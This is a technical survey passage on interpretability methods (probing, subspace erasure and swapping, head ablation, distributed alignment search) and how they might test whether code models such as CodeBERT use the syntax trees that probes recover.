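For `f(a) + b`, an experimenter could mask the closing bracket, erase *S* from all six tokens at layer 5 of CodeBERT, and run layers 6 to 12 as usual. If CodeBERT uses *S* to predict the missing bracket, the probability of `)` should fall much more than after erasing a random subspace of the same size. The random subspace serves as a control because removing any 128 of the 768 dimensions could damage the model.

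*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied this kind of test to English, with random directions as the control. Probes identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy and the ends with 83%, but erasing this information left the model's word predictions almost unchanged. Phrase boundaries are similar to what the AST-Probe recovers, so erasing that syntax might also have little effect on a code model's predictions.

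But erasing what one probe found may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Erasing that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read *y* from the second. If the later layers also read the second copy, the predictions stay the same even though they depend on *y*. If the later layers read only the first, the predictions collapse even though *y* is still stored.

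Jiang found this in small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In a transformer trained on that task, a newly trained probe scored 1.000 both before and after the erasure. Jiang then repeatedly trained a probe and erased what it found until no linear probe beat chance. After this, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task. Erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

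For CodeBERT, the equivalent check is to train a new AST-Probe after erasing *S*. If the new probe still scored about 0.75, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the model needs the tree. If the probe scored no better than the baselines and CodeBERT still predicted the bracket, that would be good evidence that the prediction doesn't depend on the tree, at least in any form the AST-Probe can recover.

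A more thorough method, *LEACE* (2023), removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict a set of labels. It would not necessarily remove the tree, because the AST-Probe gets the order of the splits from squared lengths, which a linear classifier cannot compute.

The effect of erasure also depends on the layer. In *LEACE*'s tests on English, erasing parts of speech had its main effect in layer 11, although probes for them do best in earlier layers. Jiang found the opposite order in pretrained models, with ablation doing the most damage several layers before probes did best. The AST-Probe's peak in layers 4 to 8 is therefore a poor guide to where erasing *S* would matter, so the test should cover every layer.

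### Swapping the contents of a subspace

Swapping replaces the part of a hidden state inside *S* with the corresponding part from another input, called the source:

```
h_base  ←  h_base − P_S(h_base) + P_S(h_source)
```

In the same three-dimensional space as before, swapping syntax from a source state of (2, 5, 3) into a base state of (4, 1, 7) gives (2, 5, 7). Unlike erasure, a swap gives a specific prediction that the model should behave as if the base had the source's syntax.

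A good pair of inputs has the same tokens in the same places but different trees. One such pair is:

```
return f(a) + b
def f(a): b
```

Both lines are valid Python and have seven tokens. If the experimenter masks the sixth token, the lines visibly differ only in their first word. The correct answer is an operator in the first line and a colon in the second, because `f(a)` is a call in the first and part of a function header in the second.

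The experimenter would then copy the *S* parts of `f`, `(`, `a` and `)` from the second line into the first. If CodeBERT now favours a colon, and swapping a random subspace doesn't have this effect, that is strong evidence that CodeBERT uses *S*. If it still predicts an operator, that is evidence against its using *S* only if swapping the *whole* hidden states of those four tokens does produce a colon. Otherwise the model may be attending to `return`, which the swap doesn't change.

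### Switching off heads and single links

An experimenter can switch off a head by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Using the average keeps the inputs to later layers closer to their normal values. An experimenter can also block a single attention link, such as the one from the masked bracket in `f(a) + b` back to the opening bracket.

Neither change tests the syntactic subspace by itself. One could test it by removing only the part of a head's output that lies in *S*. If this reduced CodeBERT's accuracy at predicting the bracket more than doing the same to random heads in the same layer, the head would be supplying syntax that the model uses.

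In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared erasure with blocked links. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to complete sequences with 20 or more types of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to identify which opening bracket is still unmatched.

Sharma and colleagues found that probes could read nesting depth and tree distances from the hidden states. Erasing the depth directions or a small subspace for distances had almost no effect on the model's accuracy. But when they blocked the second layer's attention to the matching bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 0.967. Blocking a random attention link lowered it by only 0.014.

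The depth and distance information may still be useful, since further tests on the queries and keys suggested that it helps the second layer's head find the matching bracket. The probes read the second layer's hidden states, so if the information was erased at the same point, the head may already have used it. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on finding a single token.

CodeBERT could work in a similar way. An attention head might predict a masked closing bracket in `f(a) + b` by finding the opening bracket, while the syntax tree that probes recover cleanly from the middle layers plays little part in the prediction.

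### Heads that close brackets in CodeLlama

*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* examines how CodeLlama-7b finishes lines such as `print(str(1`. The model has single tokens for two, three and four closing brackets, so it has to choose the right number in one step. The study used 168 prompts:

| Closing brackets needed | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 100% |
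| 3 | 84 | 76.2% |
| 4 | 28 | 100% |

All the errors came from prompts with nine to eleven opening brackets. The prompts that needed four closing brackets never had more than eight opening ones, which probably explains why the model did better on them.

The researchers used the *logit lens* to measure what each part of the model contributes. They multiplied the output of a layer or head by the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into a score for every token. They then took the correct answer's score and subtracted the score of a wrong answer with one bracket fewer. A head that adds 3 to the score for `))` and 1 to the score for `)` contributes 2, while a head that adds 3 to both contributes 0.

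When two brackets were needed, the correct token typically entered the top ten at layer 18 of 32 and first ranked highest at layer 25. For three and four brackets, it ranked highest only in the last layers. Attention generally contributed at least as much as the feed-forward networks, and a few heads accounted for most of attention's contribution.

Head 0 of layer 30 and head 24 of layer 27 stood out. Both attend mainly to the innermost function call that is still open. The first promotes the correct number of brackets in all three tasks. The second always promotes two brackets, so it helps when the answer is two and works against the correct answer otherwise.

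The logit lens measures only what a head adds directly to the final scores, so it misses heads that work by passing information to later heads. The researchers also didn't switch any heads off, so their results don't show what the model would do without a given head.

In a later intervention study, *Failure by Interference*, some of the same researchers (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on lines that needed one to four closing brackets. In CodeLlama, the output of head 0 in layer 30 was almost always right when considered alone, while the full model averaged 96% accuracy. They concluded that the models contain reliable heads but that less reliable components sometimes outweigh them.

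They then multiplied the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, doing this to ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on lines that needed three or four brackets. Strengthening twenty heads in CodeLlama hardly changed its score on HumanEval, a general programming test (30.5% before, 29.9% after).

This shows that the heads can determine the prediction, but not that the model needs them. In Pythia-6.9b, Rai and colleagues found two separate sets of four heads that each raised accuracy to about 100%. Because of this redundancy, switching off one set might have little effect, so a small drop in accuracy after ablating a head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

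The task also provides little evidence about syntax trees. The prompts all follow a few templates, such as `print(str(str(572`, and the model can solve them by counting unclosed brackets, without representing `str(572` as a `call` or identifying where its `argument_list` starts.

### Heads that link variables to their definitions

Zhao and Du did switch heads off, masking the eight most strongly linked to variable definitions. The table shows how accurately Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B filled in missing variable names:

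| Model and language | All heads on | Top 8 masked | 8 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

Removing the top heads hurts more than removing random ones in every row, so the models do use them. But Qwen loses only about four points without them, so it must have other ways to find most of the names. In Llama's Python result, removing random heads causes a drop of 0.040, compared with 0.070 for the top heads. A single random set isn't enough to tell how unusual that 0.030 difference is.

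Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, show how much such results can depend on the set-up. They looked for small groups of heads and feed-forward blocks that make code models choose between Python and another language, and compared each group with 30 random groups of the same size. The search found a group that beat the random ones in 1 of 15 cases when it could keep 12 components, and in 6 of 15 when it could keep 40. Zhao and Du's results could similarly depend on their choice of eight heads.

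Variable definitions are part of data flow, which attention already reflected better than it reflected syntax. The ablation therefore supports the claim that models use links between identifiers, but it does not show whether they use the nested constituents that the AST-Probe recovers.

### Information that later layers can't use yet

A probe may also be able to read information in a model before the model's own layers can. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for such a delay in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They gave the model short Python programs whose answer was a single digit and studied the last token's hidden state in two ways.

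The first was an ordinary linear probe for the answer. For the second, they removed the program from the prompt, leaving only the question. They then copied the hidden state from the original run into the same layer of the run on this shorter prompt and ran the remaining layers. If the model still gave the right digit, its own layers could evidently decode the answer from that state.

The probe usually succeeded first. Among programs where both methods eventually worked, the average gap was 10.7 layers, about 38% of the model's depth. Across sixteen models it ranged from 24% to 42%. (The gap can't be negative, because the second point is defined as the first layer where both methods succeed.)

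Chen and colleagues call the interval "brewing" and tested it with further interventions. In some programs, the probe could read the answer but the model never became able to decode it. Copying the early hidden state into the last few layers corrected 22 to 38% of these cases. In the corrected cases, the model could use the information, although its normal processing had not put it into a usable form.

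The delay may be shorter in normal operation. In the original run, later layers can combine the last token's hidden state with those of the program's tokens. The shortened prompt omits the program, so a state that is useful only in combination with those tokens would count as unusable.

These experiments concern the results of programs, not their syntax trees, but they make it risky to assume that CodeBERT's later layers can use a tree as soon as the AST-Probe can read it. Testing syntax would require a different method, because a tree is spread over many tokens and copying one hidden state can't transfer it.

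### Interventions on English syntax

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) carried out swaps of this kind on English in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, using pairs such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked". The first sentence can end after "liked" because "who" is the verb's object. The second still needs an object, such as "him".

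They used a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a direction *a* in the hidden-state space and swaps only the part of the hidden state along it:

```
h_base  ←  h_base + (h_source · a − h_base · a) a
```

Training adjusts *a* so that the swap makes the model continue the base sentence as if it were the source. The method therefore selects the direction by its effect on the model's predictions, whereas the AST-Probe selects *S* by how well it predicts the tree.

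A direction learned this way might work only on its training sentences. To check, Boguraev and colleagues learned directions from some constructions and tested them on others, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". In Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, the directions transferred much better to the new constructions than to two control tasks, including subject-verb agreement. This is good evidence that the models use a partly shared mechanism across these constructions.

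Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, applied the method to sentences with such a gap that vary in how acceptable English speakers find them. "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" does not. The direction learned from simple sentences had more effect on the more acceptable sentences, which suggests that the models use the same mechanism for both kinds but partly block it in the less acceptable ones. As a control, they retrained each direction with the two answers reversed and subtracted the effect of the retrained direction.

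Erasure has also given positive results. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese and to convert sentences into logical forms. They tested it on phrase combinations that were absent from its training data. They used LEACE to erase, from every layer in turn, the labels that mark where each phrase begins and ends.

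On one of the two types of new sentence, an isolated part of the network got more than 90% right. Erasing the phrase boundaries reduced its accuracy to almost zero in both tasks. Erasing grammatical links between words also reduced accuracy on logical forms to almost zero but left some translations correct, so part of the network's solution didn't depend on those links.

The effect of erasing syntactic information evidently depends on the model and the task, since erasing phrase boundaries hardly affected the model in *Amnesic Probing*. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) likewise notes that in earlier work, erasing what a probe had found changed English models' behaviour predictably, but not consistently across models or probes.

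### The missing test on code

Some studies of code models describe their methods as causal but do not change the hidden states that probes read. *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?* (2024) masks chosen types of AST node in the input and compares the effect with masking random tokens. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2023) varies the input code and settings such as the number of layers. Both methods can show which code a model handles poorly.

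Jiang's experiments come closer, because one task was to count the unclosed brackets in Python functions. But a bracket count is not a syntax tree, and this one also included brackets inside strings and comments.

Most of the tools for the missing test already exist. The AST-Probe of Hernández López and colleagues supplies a basis for *S*, and a parser can check any number of pairs like `return f(a) + b` and `def f(a): b`. An experimenter could swap *S* between the two lines of each pair, then use distributed alignment search to learn the direction that best changes the prediction.

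If the learned direction worked and lay mostly inside *S*, the AST-Probe would have found syntax that CodeBERT uses. If it worked but lay mostly outside *S*, and swapping *S* had no effect, CodeBERT would be relying on information that the probe doesn't capture. Either conclusion would require testing the direction on other kinds of code first, because a direction that only made colons more likely would also work on these pairs.
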